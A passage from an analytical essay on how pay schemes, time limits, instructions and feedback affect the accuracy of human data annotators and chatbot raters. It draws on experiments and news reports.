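The students' attitudes also mattered. Those who found the work more meaningful had a lower error rate and typed more, by nearly 700 words a day for each step up the rating scale. Students who had expected to earn more typed more but made more mistakes. Heywood and colleagues estimated that "committed" students on fixed pay with few checks would do about as well as "uncommitted" students on piece rates with many checks. Their measure of commitment is doubtful, though, because it included thinking that other internships were hard to find, which may reflect a lack of choice more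 than attachment to the work.

### When a piece rate improved quality

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, hired temporary workers for two days to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. Thirty-five earned a flat $9 an hour, and 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. They had to match each letter with its address label and put the right enclosures in the envelope. They then looked up the address in a long list and completed a record, which was easy but tedious. Managers collected the envelopes every hour but left the records until the end of the day, which suggested that nobody would check the records as closely.

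The workers on piece rates made fewer mistakes, even though this seems like ideal work for cutting corners. They averaged 0.20 recording errors per envelope, compared with 0.49 under flat pay. They also made far fewer serious errors, such as mismatched labels, although that difference was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for the day and workers' characteristics. Output was about the same, at 13 envelopes an hour under the piece rate and 14 under flat pay.

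Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that workers took piece rates as a sign that the employer could probably check the quality of their work, since she must be able to count each person's output. They also considered whether people took more care because they earned more on the piece rate, about $10.60 an hour. In a separate test, they surprised some workers with $18 an hour, twice the usual wage, and found little effect on quality.

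They then tested the clue explanation in a laboratory game. Students playing managers chose flat pay or a piece rate, and students playing workers chose a quality level of 1 or 2. Managers who could detect poor work could offer a piece rate for free, while the others had to pay extra. When managers chose the pay, quality averaged 1.8 under the piece rate and 1.3 under flat pay. When a computer chose the pay at random, so that workers could learn nothing about the manager from it, the piece rate lowered average quality to 1.2, compared with 1.4 under flat pay.

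This shows that the mechanism can work, though the researchers designed the game so that the workers' inference would be correct. The envelope experiment was also a fairly mild test. The piece rate supplied only about a quarter of earnings, whereas many crowdworkers have no hourly base pay. The piece rate didn't make people work faster either, so the experiment couldn't show whether extra speed makes them less careful.

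### Why the results differ

The factory workers had good reason to think that nobody could trace their mistakes, while the envelope packers didn't know what their temporary employer could see. The closely checked students knew that poor work could cost them money. Workers' expectations about the consequences of mistakes explain these results better than any general rule that piece rates help or harm quality.

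Hong and colleagues similarly point out that many earlier studies that found little or no loss of quality under piece rates took place where employers could see quality or penalise mistakes. Workers who installed car windscreens, for example, had to redo defective installations at their own cost. An earlier experiment with a bonus for quantity, in one of the same Fujian factories, found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe quality.

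The 2015 paper also describes a study of academic referees, whose work has more in common with rating chatbot answers. When an economics journal paid them to submit reports before a deadline, they became faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

A new annotator may be careful because she doesn't know what the client checks. This effect probably fades after several weeks, as she gets a better idea of the checks. The form of pay may not tell her much about them. On a platform where almost every client pays by the piece, a piece rate reveals as little about a particular client's checks as the computer's random choice did in the laboratory.

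Accuracy on piece-rate work can fall for reasons other than pay. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes a task in which workers drew boxes around every face in a photograph. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, as it would if workers earned the same for every photograph and hurried through the crowded ones. Regular feedback on test items improved accuracy, but paying more for photographs with more faces didn't, and neither did bonuses after the task. Crowded photographs may simply demand more concentration, and paying for each face rewards the number of boxes regardless of how well they fit.

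### Pay on acceptance

Some platforms pay only for work that passes a quality assessment. In August 2026, a researcher wrote in The Conversation about interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, part of an ongoing project. Chinese platforms and companies often pay only after confirming that the work meets a preset standard, so people can spend hours on tasks without earning anything. US platforms generally pay on submission, according to the article, though Mechanical Turk is an exception.

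Whether this makes annotators careful depends on what the platform rejects. If it rejects only the wrong labels, the annotator in the example above still earns more by spending 5 seconds on each label. If it rejects whole batches, a few mistakes can cost her far more.

Suppose the platform checks ten labels from each batch and pays for the whole batch only if at least eight are right. An annotator who works fast passes 53 per cent of the time and is paid for an average of about 378 labels an hour. If she works carefully, she passes 89 per cent of the time but is paid for only about 321. If the platform requires nine correct labels, careful work earns more, with about 237 paid labels an hour compared with about 176 for fast work. But the careful annotator then goes unpaid for about a third of her batches, even though most of the labels in them are right.

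The interviewees had very limited rights to appeal against such decisions and didn't know whether a person or an AI agent had assessed their work. An annotator who can't challenge a mistaken rejection has a reason to give the answer she thinks the assessor expects, even when she believes it is wrong. If the assessor is a model with a consistent bias, the labels that pass could share that bias. The interviews show that these effects are possible, but ten people's accounts of their pay can't show how often they occur.

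### Hourly pay with a quota

Hourly pay removes the reward for each extra label. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an employer should use such weak incentives for tasks that are hard to measure, and give tasks that are easy to measure to different workers, with stronger incentives. For example, a vendor could pay one group by the piece to transcribe clearly printed receipts, which are easy to check, and another group by the hour to compare chatbot answers.

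Hourly pay protects care only if workers don't also have to meet quotas that act like a piece rate. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns that a vendor charging by the hour may still run its workforce like a call centre, with productivity quotas that keep its prices competitive. iMerit, a vendor on Amazon's labelling service, charged clients $6.12 an hour per worker, which leaves little room for slow work. The paper raises quotas only as a possibility, but the Google raters who feared losing their jobs over target times describe much the same arrangement.

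This kind of quota is a minimum speed, unlike the all-or-nothing sets that improved work in Mason and Watts's word puzzle. Its effect depends on how high the vendor sets it. At 300 labels an hour, the annotator who takes 10 seconds per label can meet it easily and gains nothing by going faster. At 400, she has to hurry or risk her job, even though she earns the same either way under her contract. The students who typed questionnaires on fixed pay also had a minimum output, and their error rate was no higher than that of the lightly checked group on piece rates. A quota that people can comfortably reach may therefore do little harm, but it won't stay comfortable if the vendor raises it whenever most people meet it.

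## How much accuracy is lost when annotators are rushed?

An annotator who speeds up to meet a quota may lose a lot of accuracy or hardly any. On most tasks, accuracy rises quickly at first as people spend more time, then more slowly, and eventually levels off. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. The loss from a time limit therefore depends on where the limit falls on this curve, which differs between easy and hard items.

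### The speed-accuracy curve

A simple way to write the curve is

A(t) = c − (c − g) × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time spent on an item, g is the accuracy of a pure guess, and c is the best accuracy the annotator could reach with unlimited time. The constant τ measures how long the item takes to work out. After τ seconds, accuracy has risen about 63 per cent of the way from g to c.

Suppose an annotator chooses between two labels, so she would be right half the time by guessing and 95 per cent of the time with no time limit. Let τ be 10 seconds for an easy item and 60 seconds for a hard one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the effect of a time limit can vary.

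| Time spent | Accuracy on the easy item | Accuracy on the hard item |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 94.9% | 78.4% |
| 30 seconds | 92.8% | 67.7% |
| 15 seconds | 85.0% | 60.0% |

Cutting the time from 60 seconds to 30 lowers accuracy by about 2 points on the easy item and 11 on the hard one. Cutting it again to 15 seconds lowers accuracy by about 8 more points on both. If nine items in ten are easy, the first cut lowers average accuracy by only 3 points, so a vendor that tracks the average could overlook most of the drop on the hard items.

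On some items, extra time doesn't improve accuracy because the annotator lacks the knowledge to do better, as may have happened with Ho and colleagues' recordings of accented speech.

### A limit on looking time

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested time limits on image labelling because a fixed time would make hourly pay more predictable. Clients usually pay a flat rate based on an estimate of how long a task takes, which underpays slow workers.

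Thirty people recruited on Prolific had to identify ten breeds of dog. They first studied 50 pictures of each breed and then had to name at least 27 out of 30 dogs correctly with no time limit. In the test itself, each person saw 250 pictures, one at a time, for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. A rapid series of other images then erased any lingering impression of the dog, and participants could take as long as they liked to choose a breed.

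Average accuracy was 88.3 per cent at 0.1 seconds, 97.8 per cent at 1 second and 96.0 per cent at 2.5 seconds. Most of the gain came within the first second, which fits the curve. The small drop after that may be chance, since each group had only ten people, but Lim and colleagues suggest boredom. People in the slowest group couldn't answer until the picture disappeared, and four of them complained about the wait.

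Those averages count Cairn and Yorkshire terriers as one breed because participants found them especially hard to tell apart, so confusing the two doesn't lower the score. The study also had no group with unlimited time. Lim and colleagues instead compared their results with an older dataset in which workers labelled small pictures of things like frogs and aeroplanes without a time limit. The one-second group did about as well as those workers, but this doesn't show that a one-second limit is harmless, because the pictures and the workers were different.

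The shortest time limit reduced accuracy much more for some pictures than for others. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy fell from 95.0 per cent at 1 second to 68.8 per cent at 0.1 seconds. For pictures with people or other subjects besides the dog, it fell from 99.0 to 80.0 per cent. It fell less for dark-coloured dogs, from 95.7 to 88.6 per cent. Viewers have to find a small dog before they can identify it, which probably takes up most of a brief glimpse.

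Lim and colleagues then tested whether voting could correct these errors. They grouped answers from three people and kept a label only if it had a two-thirds majority. At 0.1 seconds, 99.6 per cent of the labels they kept were correct, but they kept labels for only 161 of the 250 pictures, compared with 212 at 1 second. So few pictures passed that the rule must in practice have required all three people to agree. A client using it would avoid most of the errors but would have to pay to have more than a third of the pictures labelled again.

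### Slow answers can be wrong too

Records of how long annotators choose to spend on each item often seem to contradict the speed-accuracy curve. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) analysed over 23,000 judgements by Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India. For one cent per judgement, workers decided whether a web page described a person, place or thing named in a news article. Accuracy was lower among the fastest and slowest judgements. The most accurate US judgements took between 80 and 1,500 seconds, and the most accurate Indian ones took between 80 and 600.

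The recorded time runs from when a worker accepted the task until she submitted it, so the longest times, such as 25 minutes for a one-cent question, probably include meals, phone calls and other tasks. Venanzi and colleagues assume that careless workers tend to be unusually fast or unusually slow, and that conscientious ones fall in between.

The pattern also varied by item. Among 13 items with enough judgements to compare, slower workers were clearly more accurate on three and clearly less accurate on two. The other eight showed no clear relationship between speed and accuracy. Workers could match "Switzerland" to the right page almost at a glance, and the most precise judgements from Indian workers on it took between 5 and 20 seconds. "Southern Avenue" could mean several things, so a worker might have to open the page and read it.

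Hard items can take longer and still produce more errors, so slow answers can be less accurate even when the extra time helps. Lim and colleagues found that about 95 per cent of the people in the older picture dataset took longer, on average, over their wrong answers than their right ones. They suggest that a time limit would therefore reduce accuracy only a little, because people were going to get some pictures wrong however long they looked. That doesn't follow, because the same people might have made even more mistakes on those pictures with less time. Only an experiment that changes the time allowed for the same items can show how much accuracy a limit would lose.

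### Time limits that did no harm

Several such experiments have asked people to judge whether a document is relevant to a search topic. Developers use these judgements to test search engines. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported that time limits improved the judgements and that 25 to 30 seconds per document worked best. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full.

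In the first experiment, workers took as long as they liked. In the second, the document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, though workers could still answer afterwards. The researchers combined the answers of five workers for each document and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the combined answers agreed with an expert's labels.

| Time limit | Agreement, US workers | Agreement, Indian workers |
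|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Three seconds was too short, and seven was also too short for the Indian workers. Scores were lower at 30 seconds than at 15, but this difference is harder to interpret because everyone started with the longest limit and ended with the shortest. Workers in the first experiment had done worst on their first couple of documents, so lack of practice may have lowered the 30-second scores.

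The third experiment avoided this problem by keeping each worker on one time limit throughout. It used the same documents as the untimed experiment. The limits made little difference to average agreement with the expert, which was 0.50 at 15 seconds, 0.48 at 30 seconds and about 0.49 with no limit.

The claim that time limits improve quality rests mainly on the fourth experiment. It compared ten display times, from 6 to 50 seconds, and spent the same total time on each document, so a shorter display meant more workers. Agreement among US workers reached 0.61 at 30 seconds, well above the 0.50 they had reached without a limit. But the scores varied erratically. US workers scored 0.54 at 25 seconds, which is supposedly near the ideal, and the same at 6 seconds, when each document received 25 judgements instead of 6. The gain is probably also overstated, because 0.61 is the best of ten noisy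 scores.

The fourth experiment also differed in that workers had to keep the document open for the full time, so a 30-second limit was also a 30-second minimum. Many workers would otherwise have been quicker, since half of the US judgements in the untimed experiment took 13 seconds or less. If the fourth experiment did improve quality, one reason may be that it stopped workers from rushing.

*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) suggests that short time limits don't always reduce quality. It tested 60 people with limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds and found no significant loss of quality at 15 seconds. Participants had the best experience with short summaries and a 60-second limit, so people may dislike a limit even when it doesn't reduce their accuracy.

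Annotators can judge relevance under short time limits partly because skimming a document is often enough to see what it is about. Limits may also keep annotators focused. Maddalena suggests that too much time invites distraction and attracts lazy workers. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure.

A time limit can save time without removing useful work. With no limit, about four in five US judgements took 32 seconds or less, but the slowest took nearly ten minutes. A 30-second limit would affect only about a fifth of these judgements, and some of the time it removed would be idle. A 5-second limit would interrupt four workers in five, most of whom would presumably still be reading.

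The longer limits worked better for some topics than others. Agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, eye damage from ultraviolet light and carbon monoxide poisoning. Agreement on these topics was low at most display times, which suggests that workers lacked knowledge more than time. Maddalena nevertheless recommends time limits for general topics rather than technical ones.

### When a skim is not enough

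A short time limit reduces accuracy far more when the answer depends on reading a long text. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests reading comprehension with four-option questions about stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. One group of annotators read the whole text at their own pace. Another group saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer.

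On half the questions in the final dataset, most of the timed annotators chose the wrong answer. They earned a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 in bonuses per ten questions, so they got about five right, compared with two or three for guessing. Their results on the check questions suggest they were making an honest effort. When three new annotators answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority answer was right 93.5 per cent of the time.

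Part of this gap arises because Pang and colleagues paid the question writers extra for questions that timed readers got wrong and untimed readers got right. The 93.5 per cent is also a majority vote, while the timed average comes from individuals. A vendor can't use the experiment to estimate how many errors people would make on an ordinary reading task under a similar limit. It does show that motivated people who do well with enough time can get half their answers wrong when rushed.

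### How long it takes to check a chatbot's answer

Chatbot raters often have to read long answers and judge whether they are true. Suppose a rater reads 250 words a minute, which may be too fast for technical material. She would need 2 minutes to read a 500-word answer and 4 minutes to read two.

| Time limit | Time left after reading one answer | Time left after reading two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
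| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 28 minutes | 26 minutes |

Annotators working under a time limit need time to decide on their ratings and enter them, as well as to read and check facts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators read pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair with no facts to check, so a 5-minute limit would leave a typical annotator no time to check anything. Individual medians ranged from under 2 minutes to about 7, so a single limit would put much more pressure on some annotators than on others.

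For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), three freelancers with fact-checking experience marked each fact in a paragraph as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Paragraphs averaged 21 facts and took 3 to 5 minutes each, or 9 to 14 seconds per fact. The freelancers earned $2 per paragraph, which gave them a reason to hurry. When two of them marked the same facts, they agreed on 74 to 85 per cent, depending on which model had written the text.

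In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranging from master's students to professors needed 15 to 30 minutes to fact-check an answer of 50 to 150 words, even with software that split it into claims and looked for evidence. Without the software, a 400-word answer took more than four hours. These annotators had more to do than most raters, because they judged five pieces of evidence for each claim and rewrote whatever was false. But they also had software that a rater may not get, and they still had to search further for a third of the claims.

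If each 500-word answer took as long to check as one of the freelancers' paragraphs, a pair would need 6 to 10 minutes, so cutting the limit from 30 minutes to 15 would mostly remove spare time. If each took as long as one of Wang and colleagues' short answers, a pair would need 30 to 60 minutes, and even the 30-minute limit would be too short. With a 5-minute limit, the rater couldn't check a pair properly at either pace. She would have to rely on what she already knew and on how convincing the answers sounded, and a reward model trained on her ratings could learn to favour the same qualities.

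Google told contractors rating Bard, its earlier chatbot, to grade some answers using their current knowledge or a quick web search, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, contractors had to judge how helpful and accurate Bard's dosage advice was for a blood-pressure drug. A longer time limit alone might not have improved that rating much, because a contractor who followed the guidelines had no reason to use the extra time.

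Google's raters have described the pressure of target times, but we can't tell from their accounts how many ratings are wrong as a result. We can't estimate that number from the experiments on dogs, search results and stories either, because the relationship between time and accuracy differed greatly across those tasks. Measuring it would require giving comparable raters the same answers under different time limits and checking their ratings against careful fact-checks.

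### How clients and vendors set the time

Many vendors hold annotators to an average handling time, the time a task of a given type should take on average, rather than cutting them off after a fixed time. *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* (Chandhiramowuli) describes how this works at annotation centres in India. The client and the vendor agree on the figure at the start of a project. Clients push for a lower figure to get their data sooner, and vendors try to resist unrealistic demands without damaging the relationship. Managers then turn the figure into hourly targets and monitor each worker's output and accuracy.

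One manager told Chandhiramowuli that the industry standard for drawing a box around an object was 6 seconds. That comes to 600 boxes an hour without pauses. If the client negotiates the figure down to 5 seconds, the target rises to 720.

An average time target is more flexible than a cut-off, because an annotator can save time on easy items and spend it on hard ones. If she takes 30 seconds to box a cyclist half hidden behind a van, she could get back on target by drawing the next twelve boxes in 4 seconds each. This does little harm if those boxes are easy, but on a crowded street she may have no easy boxes to hurry through. If her manager checks the count every hour, she also can't make up the time the next morning.

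Lim and colleagues recommend choosing a time limit through trials and letting workers submit early so that they don't get bored. They also suggest allowing more time for pictures on which workers disagree. A vendor could set handling times similarly, by timing careful annotators on a sample that includes hard items and checking how accuracy changes as the time gets shorter. If the client later sends harder material, the vendor would need to repeat the trial, because a target that once removed only idle time could cut into the time annotators need for checking.

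## How much label error comes from unclear instructions and missing feedback?

More time doesn't help an annotator who doesn't know what the client wants. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* recounts one AI worker's complaint to The Guardian of "vague or incomplete instructions", minimal training and unrealistic time limits. Experiments can separate the effect of instructions from that of deadlines by giving people the same items and changing only the instructions.

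### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because it settles in advance which drivers break the law. A ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard because someone still has to decide what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to write but leave less to work out when people apply them. Rules suit cases that come up often and look alike, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

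Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, apply this distinction to labelling. They recruited 307 people through Prolific and asked them to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a person in a wheelchair. Everyone saw the same photographs, in random order. Participants had no time limit, and the instructions stayed on the screen throughout. Each person was randomly given one of three versions of the instructions.

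| Instructions | What counted as barrier-free | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | No steps, except a doorstep or kerb up to 2 cm high; ramps easy to use, safe and fitted with a handrail | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, except a small doorstep or kerb if technically necessary; ramps easy to use and safe | 76.8% |
| Standard | Accessible for wheelchair users without another person's help | 74.9% |

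Annotators given the full rules had an error rate of 14.4 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent for those given the standard, a reduction of over two-fifths. Those given the incomplete rules did hardly better than those given the standard.

About half the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Accuracy was 80.1 per cent with the bonus and 78.2 per cent without it. The bonus had a larger effect on time. People who could earn it spent an average of 3.14 seconds on each image, 27 per cent longer than the 2.47 seconds the others spent. The instructions made less difference to time, with averages of 2.95 seconds under the rules and 2.56 under the standard. People with both the rules and the bonus took the longest, at 3.4 seconds, and were the most accurate.

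The bonus clearly improved accuracy only among people who had the full rules. Laux and colleagues also found that slower annotators were more accurate with the rules but not with the other instructions. Clear instructions may therefore help extra effort improve accuracy, since someone who doesn't know that ramps need handrails won't find out by looking at a ramp for longer. The evidence is only suggestive, because annotators chose their own pace, and a significant effect in one group doesn't prove that the bonus worked better there than in the others.

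Vague instructions can also reduce pay. An annotator with the average accuracy for the rules would earn the bonus about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for one with the average accuracy for the standard. A vendor who ties pay to accuracy but writes poor guidelines may penalise annotators for not knowing something they weren't told.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The best group's accuracy is 86.7 per cent in the results but 87.5 per cent in the abstract. The effect of the rules appears as 14 per cent, 13 percentage points and, in one caption, 24 percentage points. The gap between the accuracy figures is 10.7 percentage points, which is 14 per cent of 74.9.

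The paper also describes the base pay of £4.50 both as payment for the whole study and as an hourly rate. If it covered the study, the bonus was worth two-thirds of base pay. If it was an hourly rate, the 4.68 minutes of labelling earned about 35 pence, and the bonus was worth more than eight times that. Either way, the bonus was generous and many people could expect to win it, unlike the one for checking an AI's greenhouse-gas figures. A weak incentive therefore probably doesn't explain the small gain.

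### Care or knowledge of the definition

One of the researchers had set the correct answers by applying the full rules, which only one group of annotators saw. Suppose a photograph shows a gentle ramp without a handrail. An annotator given the standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could get in alone, but her answer would count as wrong. An annotator with the rules would only need to check for a handrail. Part of the gap between the groups therefore reflects knowledge of the developer's definition rather than how carefully the annotators worked.

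Unclear instructions probably account for a large part of label error. People with the incomplete rules took about as long per image as those with the full rules, yet their accuracy was 8.8 points lower, so they seem to have lacked information more than diligence. Most of the gap between the standard and the rules came from entrances that the researchers had classed as not barrier-free, where annotators got 60 per cent right under the standard and 76 per cent under the rules. On barrier-free entrances, even people with the standard and no bonus got 86 per cent right. Annotators who hadn't seen the stricter criteria tended to class too many entrances as barrier-free.

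Laux and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that people given the rules still made mistakes, that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable, and that they took the rules from German building codes. The building codes are a good reason to choose this definition, but they don't show that the vague standard made anyone less careful.

However, a developer who wants a model to apply the building code needs labels that follow the code, even if the alternatives are thoughtful. The mistakes are also systematic, because annotators who don't know about the handrail requirement may all pass the same ramps.

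The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that people apply a definition more accurately when they have seen it. It doesn't show that the rules made the labels better reflect where wheelchair users can go. Researchers could test that by having wheelchair users try the entrances and scoring every group's labels against the results. An easier check would be to compare the groups only on photographs where the definitions can't conflict, such as level doorways and long flights of stairs. A gap there would suggest that clear rules also make people more careful.

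### Pictures, longer text and a second look

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested instructions on a task where many errors are easier to see. Annotators outlined the surgical instruments in images from keyhole bowel surgery. Together, 156 professional annotators from four companies and 708 Mechanical Turk workers annotated 14,040 images. Each person saw only one version of the instructions.

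The shortest version of the instructions had 168 words on seven slides. A longer one, with 446 words, added counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as text covering part of the image. The longest had 961 words and included pictures, some showing rare cases. The researchers scored each outline by how much it overlapped with a reference outline, and counted an error as severe if there was no overlap for at least one instrument.

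The longer text alone made no significant difference. Adding the pictures reduced severe errors by 13.6 to 52.3 per cent compared with the longer text, at all four companies and on Mechanical Turk. The improvement came mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well whichever instructions they had.

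These results depend less on a convention like the handrail rule, although the instructions also defined what counted as an instrument. The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as many words. Each company also used this version last, after other staff had labelled the same images with the shorter versions.

Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 professional annotators at five companies, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50 per cent) and poor images or other input data (45 per cent). The annotators expected both pictures and more comprehensive text to help. Adding pictures did help, but the extra text made no difference on its own.

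*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) found that checks by experienced staff did little to correct labels made under unclear instructions. The study gave four annotation companies the same kind of surgical images and the same three sets of instructions. The companies' 34 quality checkers could change any outline before delivery, but most severe errors remained. With the shortest instructions, checking brought no substantial improvement. With the fuller versions, the median overlap score stayed the same at two companies and rose by less than 2 per cent at the other two.

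Better instructions for the annotators improved the data far more than checking did. Checkers had the same instructions as the annotators, so they may have misunderstood the same things. Checking did help on some difficult images, including those with dark or overlapping instruments, where checkers could catch something the annotator had missed.

In the 2022 experiment, company staff also made fewer severe errors than crowdworkers. With the shortest instructions, the companies made a median of 307, compared with 549 on Mechanical Turk. The experiment doesn't show whether the staff's steadier jobs caused this gap, because the groups differed in several ways. Most of the staff worked full time in an office and did annotation as their main source of income, but they also used different software and had more chance to practise, since each of them labelled 72 images while each crowdworker labelled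 four.

### Examples that annotators copy

Examples can clarify a task with a definite answer, but they can narrow the data when annotators have to write something themselves. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the items after reading instructions with a few examples. The researchers identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then searched for it in the finished dataset.

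On average, the pattern appeared in 73 per cent of the examples and 61 per cent of the items that workers wrote. In a set of questions about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the workers' questions, although they could have asked about "the duration" or "how much time". In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the examples.

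To check whether the tasks themselves led people to the same wording, Parmar and colleagues compared items written with and without examples in the instructions for two datasets. The repeated wording was much less common without the examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused at least some of it.

This repetition can make a model seem better than it is. The researchers trained language models only on items with the pattern, then tested them on items with and without it. The smaller models scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. When the researchers trained the models on all the items, the gap narrowed. The smaller models then scored 56.4 and 52.4, and the larger ones 54.8 and 53.4. All these models are far smaller than today's chatbots, which may be less sensitive to such patterns. But the finding that people copy examples doesn't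 depend on the model, and it could apply to annotators who read a few approved answers before writing sample answers for a chatbot.

Parmar and colleagues recommend drawing examples from a large and varied pool and showing each annotator a different random selection. That wouldn't stop annotators from copying the examples, but they would copy different ones.

The layout of a task also affects how annotators label. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment on labelling hate speech in which labels differed significantly depending on whether the classification questions appeared on one screen or two. People may treat categories as alternatives when they see them side by side, which could explain the difference. The experiment doesn't establish which layout gives better labels, because there is no agreed answer for many posts. But a vendor could change the labels halfway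 through a project by redesigning the page.

### What a feedback channel does

Even good instructions won't cover every case. A feedback channel lets annotators send unclear items to the people who wrote the rules, who can decide how to label them and tell all the annotators.

Suppose a team labels 10,000 photographs of entrances, 500 of which show a ramp without a handrail, and the guidelines don't mention handrails. If all the annotators assume that such ramps are acceptable, the dataset will contain the same error 500 times. If someone asks about the first few and the client replies after the team has labelled 200 photographs, the team will have only about ten errors to correct, compared with about 200 if the reply comes after 4,000 photographs.

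These invented numbers apply only if an annotator notices the problem and has time to report it. An annotator who is confident that the ramp is fine won't ask, and one who is paid only for finished labels loses money by stopping to write a question. The question may also have to pass through a team leader, a staffing firm and a vendor before it reaches the client. On some platforms, annotators may struggle to find anyone to ask. A freelance communications expert who trained models through one such platform told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the onboarding was isolating and lacked human guidance.

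Practice is a poor substitute for feedback when annotators don't know the rule. In the experiment by Laux and colleagues, accuracy tended to rise as people worked through the 100 images, but mainly on barrier-free entrances, where they were already doing better. Their instructions left out a requirement, and they couldn't learn it by seeing more entrances.

Rädsch and colleagues gave no feedback in either experiment on surgical images. They didn't answer questions about the instructions, so that no company would gain an advantage. In an ordinary project, the client's answers might have made up for some of what the short instructions lacked. The experiments may therefore overstate the harm that short instructions do when annotators can ask for help, and understate the harm of having nobody to ask.

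The evidence for giving annotators feedback is more direct. In the face-labelling task described earlier, telling them how they did on test items improved their accuracy. But test items cover only cases whose answers the client already knows, while annotators' questions can reveal cases the client hadn't thought of. To measure how much answering questions improves labels, researchers could give two groups the same incomplete guidelines, answer questions from only one group, and compare the groups' labels on later items.

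### The skipping rule

Annotators give the vendor a simple form of feedback when they skip an item they can't judge. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had restricted skipping for GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini's answers. Previously, they could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or maths. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise.

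Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that contractors could still skip a prompt if it was missing much of its information or contained harmful material requiring a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better suited to it.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) finds this explanation largely plausible but says it looks as if Google lowered its standard to process more data.

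A rater who knows no chemistry can still tell whether a chemistry answer is badly organised. A reasonable argument against unlimited skipping is that raters with strict target times may skip whatever looks slow. Google could even learn more from the note than from a skip, because the note comes with a partial rating.

The effect on the data depends on how Google uses the note. If Google uses only the rater's views on format and has an expert check the facts, the data may lose little quality. If the rater must give a single overall score and Google ignores the note when using that score, a tidy but false answer could be rated highly. The rule shows how a client can create this risk, but neither outlet reports how the ratings changed or how many errors followed.

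### When rules hide disagreement

Rules reduce disagreement between annotators, but that doesn't always improve the data. Suppose 20 people read a joke about a religion, and half of them consider it hateful. The client then introduces a rule that a post is hateful only if it contains a slur or a threat. The joke contains neither, so all 20 now label it harmless, and the data no longer show that half of them found it hateful.

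Laux and colleagues accept that rules can do harm where a variety of views is valuable, and that standards let experts use their own knowledge. A doctor who has to follow a checklist written by a non-specialist may give a worse label than one who only has to say whether the advice in an answer is safe. On such tasks, more detailed instructions could lower quality while making the labels look more reliable.

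Majority voting also hides disagreement, but the client can at least keep the individual votes. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item, instead of the usual three to five, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They based this on simulations built from five real datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. Extra raters won't help, however, if the instructions rule out the minority view.

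Clients have to decide whether they want annotators to apply a definition or give their own opinion. A client labelling entrances under a building code wants annotators to apply the code's definition. A client asking which of two condolence messages is kinder probably wants their opinion. A rule that the longer message always wins would make raters agree, but their ratings wouldn't measure kindness. Many chatbot ratings fall in between, because raters can interpret a word like "helpful" differently, and the developer may have a definite meaning in mind for only some prompts.

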